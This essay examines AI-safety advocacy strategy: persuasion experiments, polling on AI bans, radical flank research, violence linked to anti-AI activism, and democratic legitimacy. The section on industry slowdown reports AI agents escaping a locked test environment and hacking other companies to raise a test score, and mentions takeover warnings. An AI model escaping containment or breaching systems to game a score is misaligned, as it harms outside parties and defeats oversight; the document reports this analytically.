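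By "AI risk", though, the volunteer meant points such as "we could lose control over it" or the companies not knowing how their own systems work. Nobody was asking voters to agree that everyone would die, and the volunteer thought that asking this would only demotivate them. A conversation counted as persuasive if the volunteer guessed that the voter had become more likely to support Bores, so these conversations are weak evidence of what anyone came to believe about AI.

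A commenter doubted that the voters had understood the phrase, and thought most people take losing control of AI to mean that employers, governments and big companies will use it on them without giving them a say. The commenter compared this to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers are concerned about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships. The volunteer replied that an alliance only needs the two groups to find out that both want better telescopes. That describes coalition politics fairly and would satisfy anyone counting votes for Bores, but it would be less reassuring to a campaigner who reported those conversations as evidence that voters fear extinction.

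The most ambitious of these efforts is a chatbot that tries to convince visitors that AI could kill them and everyone they love. It asks for their age, profession and counterarguments, and tailors its replies. Its creator judged about a third of the replies to be basically perfect. Visitors' ratings were mixed and included a number of zeros, which the creator attributed mostly to people who already agreed with the chatbot. Visitors who came through advertisements gave a higher average rating. The ratings come only from people who chose to leave one, and they don't show what anyone believed beforehand.

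A commenter who had studied similar messages suggested a better measure. Before and after reading, people would list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and anyone who added AI or moved it up the list would count as converted. The commenter recalled that between 30% and 65% of people had typically changed their lists this way after an article or video. This method avoids asking people to judge whether they changed their minds, but someone who has just watched a video about AI will have AI in mind when asked for a list, so the researchers would need to ask again a month later.

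One visitor told the chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five chambers loaded, not six, and should stop. The chatbot spent the conversation arguing that all six were loaded, though the visitor already agreed with it about what to do and the difference hardly mattered. Another commenter thought the chatbot should begin by asking what people believe, as counsellors do, but its creator objected that a chatbot built to convince people would be misleading them if it claimed to want their opinion. The creator was right to worry, and the same objection applies to any campaigner who uses the language of bridging to make a sales pitch.

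A chatbot could still work. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* that AI can change people's political actions as well as their attitudes. But nobody has published a controlled test of this chatbot.

### Should extinction come first?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is the wrong subject for a mass campaign. They want the public to pressure politicians, and they think three features of human psychology make this hard to achieve by warning of extinction. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a warning that AI could improve itself very quickly sounds unrealistic. And they engage most with things they can connect to their own lives, which nobody can do with an AI takeover.

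Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The first looks doubtful, because if readers push away the thought of catastrophe, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines should not have made them rate it as more possible. The third is more plausible, and Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain an exception. They say *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion because audiences knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, warnings about AI should become easier to take in as people see AI systems do alarming things. The incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026 came after this paper appeared.

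The paper's main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

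A ranking like this has to put something last, even if every message would work. The survey didn't measure whether anyone changed their opinion or acted. Each theme had three messages, so one clumsy sentence could lower a theme's average, as a line about a chatbot therapist did for mental health. People are also poor judges of what will influence them. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, researcher Ganga Shreedhar explains that people said they wanted gentle, polite climate messages, but urgent ones worked better in a trial on 350,000 people.

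Still, the British trial recorded actual signatures, and extinction came last there too. The two tests differ more on what came first. Jobs did best in the American survey, which had no messages about the environment. In the British trial, jobs came well behind the environment. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

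The founder's essay compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in one small Pennsylvania town that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition takes much less time than marching, and the town had a particular building to stop. Waging Nonviolence (2025) made a related complaint that news coverage had simply moved on after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, warned of the end of humanity. That complaint was fairer in 2025 than it is now, after Coxon's resignation post, though attention doesn't always lead to action.

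According to both the essay and the paper, a campaign about nearby harms would probably produce laws that also help against extinction. The essay's model is the campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a British girl, about the harmful content Instagram had shown her before her death. The Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than his original complaint. Similarly, a campaign about children and chatbots might bring in independent audits and pre-release safety tests, which regulators could later use on more dangerous systems. The essay describes this as its least proven claim, and Trippenbach and colleagues warn that such a campaign could produce nothing more than parental controls.

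For someone who wants a ban, the main weakness of this approach is that its demands can be met without one. Audits don't prohibit anything, a town that objects to a data centre may be content if the company builds it somewhere else, and parents may be content with a chatbot that doesn't flirt with teenagers. A further problem, according to the Bores volunteer, is that halting AI now would cause a recession, so a serious campaign for a halt would set people who fear for their jobs against people who fear extinction.

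Leading with nearby harms brings in people whom talk of extinction would keep out. One reader of the essay, who thought extinction risk massively overblown, would join a movement about visible harms but never one devoted only to extinction, which the reader expected to help AI companies with their marketing. It is less clear how long such a person would stay once the organisers mentioned extinction, their main worry. PauseAI's failure with artists suggests that some would never join.

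The essay objects only to opening with extinction when addressing the general public, and it praises ControlAI for raising extinction with lawmakers. A campaigner could follow its advice and stay candid by starting with the local data centre and then saying, in the same conversation, "I also think this technology could kill us, and that worries me more." Nobody has tested whether this order works better than the reverse.

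### What the polls ask

Opinion polls tell campaigners where the public starts, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. Respondents rated each proposal from 1, for strong disagreement, to 7, for strong agreement:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
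| Supports regulation that slows AI development | 4.90 |
| Supports public campaigns to slow it | 4.88 |
| Supports a global ban on developing sentient AI | 4.82 |
| Supports banning AGI "that is smarter than humans" | 4.66 |
| Supports a global ban on data centres big enough to train such AI | 4.64 |
| *Opposes* regulation that slows AI development | 3.40 |

Banning smarter-than-human AI was only about a quarter of a point less popular than slowing AI down. The word "ban" may therefore put off fewer people than cautious advocates fear. But the same people rated all the statements, and they may have rated them similarly to seem consistent. A better test would show each statement to a different group.

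The last row shows how much wording can matter. Someone who gives 5 to supporting a regulation should give 3 to opposing it, so an average of 4.90 for support should go with 3.10 for opposition, but the actual figure was 3.40. Some people apparently agree with whatever statement they are shown, and a poll that asks only about support will count them as supporters.

The AGI question is also only about AI smarter than humans, so we can't tell from it what the same people would think of the broader Sanders and Casar bill.

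More recent polls find large majorities for milder measures. The founder's essay cites a Gallup poll from October 2025 in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Because the question combined the two, someone worried only about leaked bank details could say yes. In Britain, *UK Compass*, based on a representative survey of 2,774 adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation. In a Gallup poll from May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their own communities. Many object to the noise and the electricity bills, so their opposition doesn't necessarily mean they support a ban on AGI.

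Poll results on extinction itself vary even more widely, so an advocate and an opponent could each quote an accurate figure and leave opposite impressions. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which 22% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% within ten. Wilson also cites a YouGov poll in which 44% called AI-caused extinction very or somewhat likely. But when Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list of five, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war.

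Survey results also depend on who is answering. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence in July 2023, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The trend is also unclear. According to the founder's essay, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite its 2025 survey as evidence that concern was holding steady at around 60%. The gap is probably due to differences in the questions asked.

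Trippenbach and colleagues report that people put AI well below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment when asked to rank society's problems. Voters can support a ban when a pollster mentions one but give it no thought otherwise.

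## Radical demands and the range of acceptable opinion

A call for a ban can affect people it never persuades. A senator who thinks a ban on superintelligence is absurd might find mandatory safety tests more reasonable by comparison, which would help the campaigners' more moderate allies. Or the senator might lose patience with everyone who worries about AI, which would hurt those allies.

People usually discuss this in terms of the Overton window, the range of publicly acceptable positions, named after Joseph Overton, who worked at a think tank in Michigan. Conceptually's *Overton window* quotes his colleague Joseph Lehman, who described a limit on politicians: they have to choose among policies that are politically acceptable at the time. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* complains that the name is now used for a very different idea, which gives people a licence to push bad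 proposals on purpose.

Sociologists have a more precise term, the radical flank effect, for the change, up or down, that a movement's radical wing causes in support for its moderate wing. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, explains that a group counts as radical if outsiders see its objectives, rhetoric or tactics as less legitimate. A group can therefore make radical demands by entirely conventional means, as MIRI does.

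### Outside pressure and inside work

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that AI safety advocates were using only half of the available methods. Nearly all worked inside the system they wanted to change, at AI companies or in policy jobs, and hardly any pressured it from outside. She had come from animal advocacy, where groups do both. The Humane League campaigns against the meat producer Tyson Foods, while the Good Food Institute celebrates Tyson's investment in a start-up that makes meat without slaughter.

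Her argument combines two mechanisms, contrast and leverage. A demand to pause AI makes a licensing law look moderate by contrast. It also creates leverage, because a company under attack has a reason to make a deal with someone milder. At the time, independent evaluators worried that AI companies would refuse them access to new models. Elmore thought that with enough public pressure the companies might beg to be evaluated. Leverage, unlike contrast, doesn't require changing anyone's opinion. An executive who still thinks a pause is ridiculous can let the evaluators in to stop the protests.

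Elmore also thought inside work had a drawback that the people doing it overlooked. Most people don't expect someone who fears a technology to help build it, so they may decide that safety staff at AI companies are insincere or want regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

The following year, another participant in AI policy debates argued that radical proposals can discredit allies, and that the image of a window hides this risk. People don't close a window by accident when they try to open it, but an extreme proposal can narrow the range of ideas taken seriously by officials, who have little time and rely on signs of credibility. After Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a worldwide halt, the policy writer regularly heard people mention "bombing datacenters". Sometimes this seemed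 to make a milder idea sound reasonable, but often people used it as proof that those who fear AI are extreme or don't understand politics.

The same writer preferred small wins that are good in themselves, are hard to reverse, and leave less to ask for next time. One example was the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order, which authorized a government office to collect information about advanced models. A later government could expand that office more easily than create one. President Trump rescinded the order, which proved easier to reverse than the writer had hoped. A statute would have been harder to undo.

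Some people with experience in Washington disagreed. One pointed out that Congress now passes few bills and that these tend to be large, which favours big requests. Another had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. They complained about people who didn't understand why something couldn't happen, but none complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. This is modest evidence, since an official who finds an idea too radical may just decline the next meeting. The writer replied that the more radical a proposal is, the better its supporters have to explain it, and asked for systematic evidence on either side.

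### Whether anyone can steer by the window

Davidmanheim (2026), in *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, argues that people who plan around these effects are mostly guessing. Someone who wants to shift opinion with a slogan has to predict how listeners will interpret it, how journalists will retell it, how opponents will use it, and how allies will respond to the opponents. All of these people have plans of their own. Davidmanheim compares this to financial markets, where prices move but most people can't profit from predicting them.

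The essay gives "Defund the Police" as an example. In 2020 some activists hoped the slogan would make it seem moderate to move part of the police budget into social services. Republicans instead linked the slogan to Democrats who had never supported it. According to Davidmanheim, it polled badly even among Black voters who strongly supported the reforms behind it.

The other main example is a failure of caution. For years many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, believed that AI might cause extinction but worried about sounding alarmist. They talked about nearer harms and built credibility while they waited for the subject to become respectable. Then new AI systems caught the public's attention almost overnight, and prominent outsiders began talking about extinction without this preparation. The cautious advocates still had public positions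 weaker than their private beliefs.

The argument therefore counts against strategic moderation as much as strategic extremism. An advocate who wants reporting rules but demands a ban, to make the rules look mild, is relying on a forecast of how opinion will move. An advocate who wants a ban but asks for reporting rules, to make a ban acceptable in five years, is relying on one too. Someone who asks for either policy because she thinks it is the right one needs no such forecast. Part of the case for small wins still holds, because a law can be worth having whatever its effect on the range of acceptable opinion. But the advice that blunter allies should keep quiet, which ControlAI ignored when it collected its signatures, does depend on that effect.

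Davidmanheim accepts that careful sequencing can work when the audience is well defined, the chain of causes is short and feedback comes quickly. Lawyers choose the order of their cases this way. One reader recalled that an effective altruist had advised them not to attend an event with British policymakers because their views sounded a little too crazy, and Davidmanheim thought the advice might have been right. An adviser who sees the same official every month can find out whether a topic is poorly received, but a columnist who hopes to move national opinion by 2030 has no similar way to check.

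Davidmanheim explains both cases in hindsight, which weakens the essay's evidence, and partly concedes the problem by warning that almost any shift in opinion is easy to explain afterwards. Police reform might have stalled in 2020 even with a gentler slogan, and AI might have made headlines when it did regardless of what effective altruists said. Experiments can better separate cause from coincidence, at least for small effects on the public.

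### Radical demands and radical tactics

The early evidence for a radical flank effect came from the American civil rights movement. Haines studied donations to seven major organisations and found support for the idea that radicals help moderates, as Waging Nonviolence (2022) recounts. White donors gave more to moderate Black organisations as more radical ones became prominent. But a moderate group's success can drive its rivals to radical tactics, so the donations alone don't establish whether radicalism led to the moderates' success or followed from it.

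Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem with two online experiments on Americans. Participants read about one activist group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately, and then about a second, moderate group whose description never changed. The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. In some versions it held peaceful marches, while in others it blocked traffic and doused meat trucks with blood and entrails, and some of its activists advocated violence. The second experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. It either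 held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

Support for the *second*, moderate group came out as follows:

| First group's tactics | First group's demand | Animal rights (1 to 7) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

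Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.8 in the second. The effect size (*d*) was about 0.14 in both. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

Radical demands made no significant difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. In the climate experiment, the average difference was about half a point, with a margin of error from a loss of roughly 2 points to a gain of roughly 3. This result is the most relevant to a ban message delivered through petitions and briefings, which combines a radical demand with moderate tactics. It gives little support to either the hope that demanding a ban makes milder laws look reasonable or the fear that it reduces support for allies.

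In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand reduced support for the group that made it. Support for this first group was 4.46 when its demand was moderate and 2.53 when it was radical. Radical tactics reduced support less, from 3.94 to 2.99. If the pattern holds for AI, an organisation that calls for a ban will lose support, while support for its allies will change little.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design made the two groups easy to contrast, because participants read about them within minutes of each other. Nobody in the experiments tried to persuade participants that the groups were the same, as Republicans did with "Defund the Police". The researchers expected such efforts to shrink the benefit to moderates and perhaps reverse it. They also measured support for a moderate group, whereas a campaigner may care more about whether a legislator will vote for a moderate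 law.

*The Radical Flank*, a later paper by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, partly supports this. It reports two experiments, with 485 and 455 people, that used fake newspaper articles about protests over a British university's catering and over fracking in the United States. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second it only lowered support for the radicals.

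### What disruption does to the cause

A movement can gain support for its moderate groups while losing support for the cause they share. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reported six experiments on extreme protest, meaning protest that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. The protests included blocking highways and vandalising property, for causes from animal rights to opposition to abortion. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it protested this way. In five, they also gave less support to its central cause, largely regardless of their politics.

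Activists don't seem to expect this. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a pilot survey in which all but seven of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they believed it would increase popular support. The same account lists inflammatory rhetoric among what people tend to regard as immoral. This suggests that calling AI developers evil could reduce public support, though it isn't a direct test of that.

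Findings on whether radical protest reduces support for the cause itself have been inconsistent. Simpson and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, found no loss of support for wider climate policy or animal welfare. In Joly's survey experiment, people disliked obstructive climate protests but did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers a study in which extreme protest reduced support for the movement but increased concern about the climate. Across these experiments, people reliably dislike the group responsible, but whether they turn against its aims is much less certain.

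Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that experiments of this kind guarantee an audience for the moderate protest, because every participant reads about either the march or the blocked road. Outside the laboratory, far more people hear about the blocked road, so it might do more for a cause even if each person who hears about it likes it less.

Ozden helped to study a real-world disruptive protest. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) examined Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and reached 1,415 of them again soon afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The more people's awareness of Just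 Stop Oil had grown, the more they tended to warm to Friends of the Earth.

Social Change Lab, which ran the study, estimated that the rise amounted to 1.75 million people, but they can't all be attributed to Just Stop Oil. The United Nations climate summit COP27 took place during the same weeks. Average support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.06 points on the survey's scale. Increased awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for about 0.02 of that, calculated by multiplying the average increase in awareness by the estimated effect of each extra point. Even this figure holds only if awareness caused the support, and people who followed the news closely that fortnight may have heard more about both groups.

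Growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to more support for climate policies. The link was slightly negative, though this could have been chance. There were also signs that awareness went with weaker support for climate policies among people who were already cool towards Friends of the Earth, and stronger support among people who liked it. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people's overall awareness, but not when they looked at changes over the fortnight.

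Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign of disruption received far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023 its small protests got more attention than a London march with at least a hundred times as many people. But newspapers filed most of the stories under civil unrest or crime. They filed nearly as many under tennis as under climate change, because activists had disrupted Wimbledon. In the *Daily Mail*, 31% of print articles about the group contained a word such as "zealots", "clowns" or "idiot". The protests did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's climate target, and they helped force politicians to talk about new oil and gas licences. Berglund and colleagues were less sure how the protests affected support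 for the climate movement or the government's treatment of protesters.

Advocates should be careful about which AI groups they compare to Just Stop Oil. The comparison is fair for Stop AI, whose founders wanted to break the law, but poor for PauseAI, which forbids lawbreaking, and worse for researchers who sign a petition.

### Violence and the movement

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to shelter in place. Callers had told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people there. According to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, he had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He had also announced that he was no longer part of the group.

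Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and security staff put out the fire. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who allegedly also tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, as OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported. Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker.

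PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over two years. *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*, from The Decoder, reports that after he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says that it answered with a firm yes and that he stopped posting.

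Commentators drew opposite lessons. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, had already blamed talk of doom for the earlier threat, in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. After the attack, she told Goldman that when prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, anxious young followers can become radicalised even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping peaceful campaigners together with violent ones. He thought the greater risk came from ignoring people's concerns, which he says happened to the Luddites before they turned to violence. A Stop AI leader said that nonviolent organising gives frightened people an alternative to violence.

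Two cases can't show whether Weiss-Blatt or the organiser is right. Both men had spent time in groups that talked about extinction, which fits Weiss-Blatt's account, and both had met resistance there when they raised violence, which fits the organiser's. Many people have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody, so any effect must be rare, but it could still lead to someone's death. Campaigners who describe a deadly emergency therefore have a strong reason to also say what they want people to do and to rule out violence.

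In the laboratory, moderate groups gained support when a more extreme group advocated violence. Simpson and colleagues thought this effect might reverse if people connected the moderates to the extremists, and in the real case people immediately connected the suspect to PauseAI. Elmore was on her way to a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when the questions began, and she said critics were smearing her group. Finding out whether the public makes the same connection would require a survey like the one around the M25 protests, conducted before and after such an attack.

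### Why AI companies called for a slower pace

In 2026, people inside the AI industry began asking for things that only outsiders had asked for in 2023. Advocates of every strategy can claim credit for this, so the order of events matters in judging their claims.

In June Dario Amodei complained in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were far too slow for AI. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its training. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter, came out a week later and had 1,324 signatories by 2 August (Willison,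 2026). According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He called for independent auditors and global cooperation. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei had also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

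In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned this into proposals for a law. Companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block dangerous training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

David Sacks saw a bid for regulatory capture. When he challenged the companies in September to slow down voluntarily, he favored product liability over a system of government approvals as the way to discipline them, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". In December he also called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*. Elmore had predicted in 2023 that people would suspect insiders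 of this.

The suspicion isn't confined to opponents of regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can gain from rules that preserve the current order. Altman had less reason to want such rules, since by Karpf's account Anthropic was beating OpenAI, though both companies might like to keep smaller rivals out.

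Sacks's challenge to slow down first is a weak test of a company's sincerity. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both slow down, but each would rather race than fall behind alone. Both would keep racing and ask the government for a rule that binds them equally. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would also ask for a rule, so the particular rules a company supports would be better evidence of its motives. A sincere company should accept limits that restrict the leader most, while one seeking regulatory capture should prefer paperwork that it can afford and a start-up can't.

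If some of the fear is sincere, it could have come from several places:

| Explanation | Evidence for it so far | What would support it further |
|---|---|---|
| Outside pressure | Amodei's call came four days after Coxon's post reached an enormous audience | Internal messages about protests, polls or the bills to ban superintelligence; companies under more pressure moving first |
| Relationships inside the companies | Staff organised in July, and their chief executives followed in September | Leaders who changed their minds after talks with safety staff; less movement at companies with few such staff |
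| The behaviour of the models | OpenAI's breach came a week before the letter, and Altman described its effect on him | Companies moving soon after their own incidents, whether or not anyone was protesting |

The explanation with the best direct evidence is the models' behaviour, because Altman said that the breach affected him and OpenAI stopped training in response. Executives favour this explanation in their accounts, though, since it is more flattering to credit new evidence than protesters. The timing is also uncertain. Gathering more than a thousand signatures across rival companies probably took longer than a week, so the organisers may well have started before OpenAI disclosed the breach. An essay of 3,800 words may likewise predate Coxon's resignation. Dated drafts would settle both questions.

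Comparing companies in September reveals little, because the four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported, and were clearly reacting to one another. The preceding months and companies outside that group offer better comparisons. If a developer had a serious incident and called for a slowdown without having protesters or prominent safety staff, that would favour the third explanation.

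The explanations can also work together. When an agent escapes, safety staff can show their managers the incident as evidence, and public attention makes it riskier for managers to ignore the staff. Coxon doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows, because he was an insider who gained influence by leaving and speaking in public.

None of this yet shows a radical flank effect, which would require someone to find Amodei's plan more acceptable *because* Bernie Sanders wants a ban. Sacks evidently did not. In Britain, where MPs had proposed a ban, Andy Burnham settled on milder principles but did not attribute them to the campaign for one. Researchers could test the effect by telling a random half of a group of legislative staff about the Sanders bill, then describing Amodei's plan to the whole group. Some of those told about the bill would also hear an opponent claim that the plan is the first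 step towards it. If hearing about the bill alone raised support for the plan, but adding the opponent's claim lowered it, Elmore and her critic would both have been right, and advocates of milder laws would have to make clear how their proposals differ from a ban.

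## Who has a legitimate say

Bernie Sanders wants Congress to forbid superintelligence, and Dario Amodei wants Congress to slow down companies like his own. Either law would affect billions of people outside the United States who have no vote there. Winning the argument in Washington would not by itself give anyone the right to decide for those people. Some ways of winning it would also be unfair to the audience.

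### Consent and mandate

According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, thinks AI companies are reshaping society without anyone's consent. In the strongest version of this argument, building AGI is like making your neighbours join you on a dangerous climb, when you only have the right to risk your own life. A company that builds AGI endangers people who have never used its products, and some company heads have said the danger includes extinction. The people endangered never agreed to the risk, so on this view the company has no right to go ahead.

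The argument from consent shows that companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build AGI, but it doesn't show that nobody should build it. Drivers, airlines and chemical plants all put strangers at risk without asking each one. If everybody had to agree, one person could block any project or any ban, so societies let public authorities decide which risks are acceptable.

*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, includes a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Only 6% wanted technology companies to be mainly responsible for governing AI, while 31% chose the Swiss government and 27% didn't know.

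Campaigners face a similar complaint. Nobody elected MIRI or PauseAI, and many people want what AGI might bring, such as a cure for an illness that will otherwise kill them. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the Yale political theorist Landemore objects that *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of a race to superintelligence, treats the public as people whom elites must protect, without asking what they want. The Collective Intelligence Project (2026), which looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about technology, warns against "authoritarian technocracy", in which society gives up participation for safety and trusts a few companies or states to develop advanced technology. A ban is different from such a monopoly, but it could also leave the public out if a few experts designed it.

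This objection is weak against someone who only asks for a law. A petition binds nobody, so a petitioner needs no mandate, and Parliament can vote down Alex Sobel's bill. The objection is much stronger against a ban that bypasses voters, such as a treaty that officials negotiate quietly and no later government can leave. It is just as strong against a private deal between company heads and safety researchers, which a bridging process might produce.

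### Counting people and hearing reasons

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Dahl defended a version of this principle in *After the Revolution?* (1970). In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are. He proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for many decisions means nearly everyone on Earth.

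The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it fits AGI fairly well, because extinction would kill everyone and a worldwide ban would deny everyone the benefits. By this standard, neither Congress nor Parliament represents everyone who should have a say. The principle leaves open whether everyone should have an equal say. A patient with two years to live may lose more from a ten-year ban than from a small risk of extinction, while a healthy child may lose more from the risk of extinction if that risk is large.

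Deliberative theories of democracy require people to exchange reasons as well as vote. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, Joshua Cohen (1989) holds that a decision is legitimate only if free and equal people could reach it by reasoning together. Jürgen Habermas similarly asks, in *Between Facts and Norms*, whether everyone a rule might affect could accept it in a rational discussion.

Suppose 64% of a country supports a ban on AGI, but three-quarters of those supporters, or 48% of the public, first thought about it when a pollster asked. The all-affected principle is satisfied within that country because everyone's opinion counted, though foreigners had no say. A deliberative theorist would want to know what happens to that support once people hear the other side. If a third of the supporters who were new to the question changed their minds, support would fall to 48%, short of a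 majority.

Real polls rarely show whether this would happen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that polls usually cover only a few judgments and give people no chance to discuss them. The pollster behind AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) says researchers have seldom measured the public's views on AI oversight against the trade-offs of each option. A summer 2025 survey by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland did let people consider an opposing argument. Its 1,202 respondents were receptive to the claim that regulation might harm innovation, yet majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals before Congress. That suggests support for regulation isn't just a reflex, but a total ban would require people to give up much more.

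The majority for a ban is untested, but that doesn't justify continuing to build AGI. The public has given even less considered approval to building it, and the companies continue while people make up their minds. A legislature could treat the 64% as a reason to examine the question urgently, and perhaps to pause development for the months that would take. Opponents would rightly object that a pause gives one side part of what it wants, but no option is neutral, because continuing to build gives the other side what it wants.

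### Does imposing a ban need as much support as lifting it?

Under the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a ban would last until scientists agreed that superintelligence "will be" done safely and the public strongly supported ending the ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* keeps the requirement for public support but asks scientists to agree only that superintelligence "can be done safely", so ending the ban would depend more on the public's consent.

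Neither text requires the same public support before a ban begins. The best defence of this asymmetry is that a legislature can repeal a mistaken ban, but nobody can undo extinction. The builders are also the ones who want other people to bear a new danger, so it seems reasonable to require them to win those people over.

But a ban can do permanent harm too, because repealing it doesn't help a patient who has died waiting for a treatment. The higher bar for lifting a ban can also let a minority keep it in place. Suppose 51% support is enough to impose the ban, but "strong public buy-in" means that 65% want superintelligence built. If support for building it later reaches 60%, the ban continues against the wishes of most people. That may seem sensible to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, but someone who puts it at one in a million will see 40% of the public overruling the rest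 for no good reason. Whether the higher bar is justified therefore depends on the risk estimate, which the two sides dispute.

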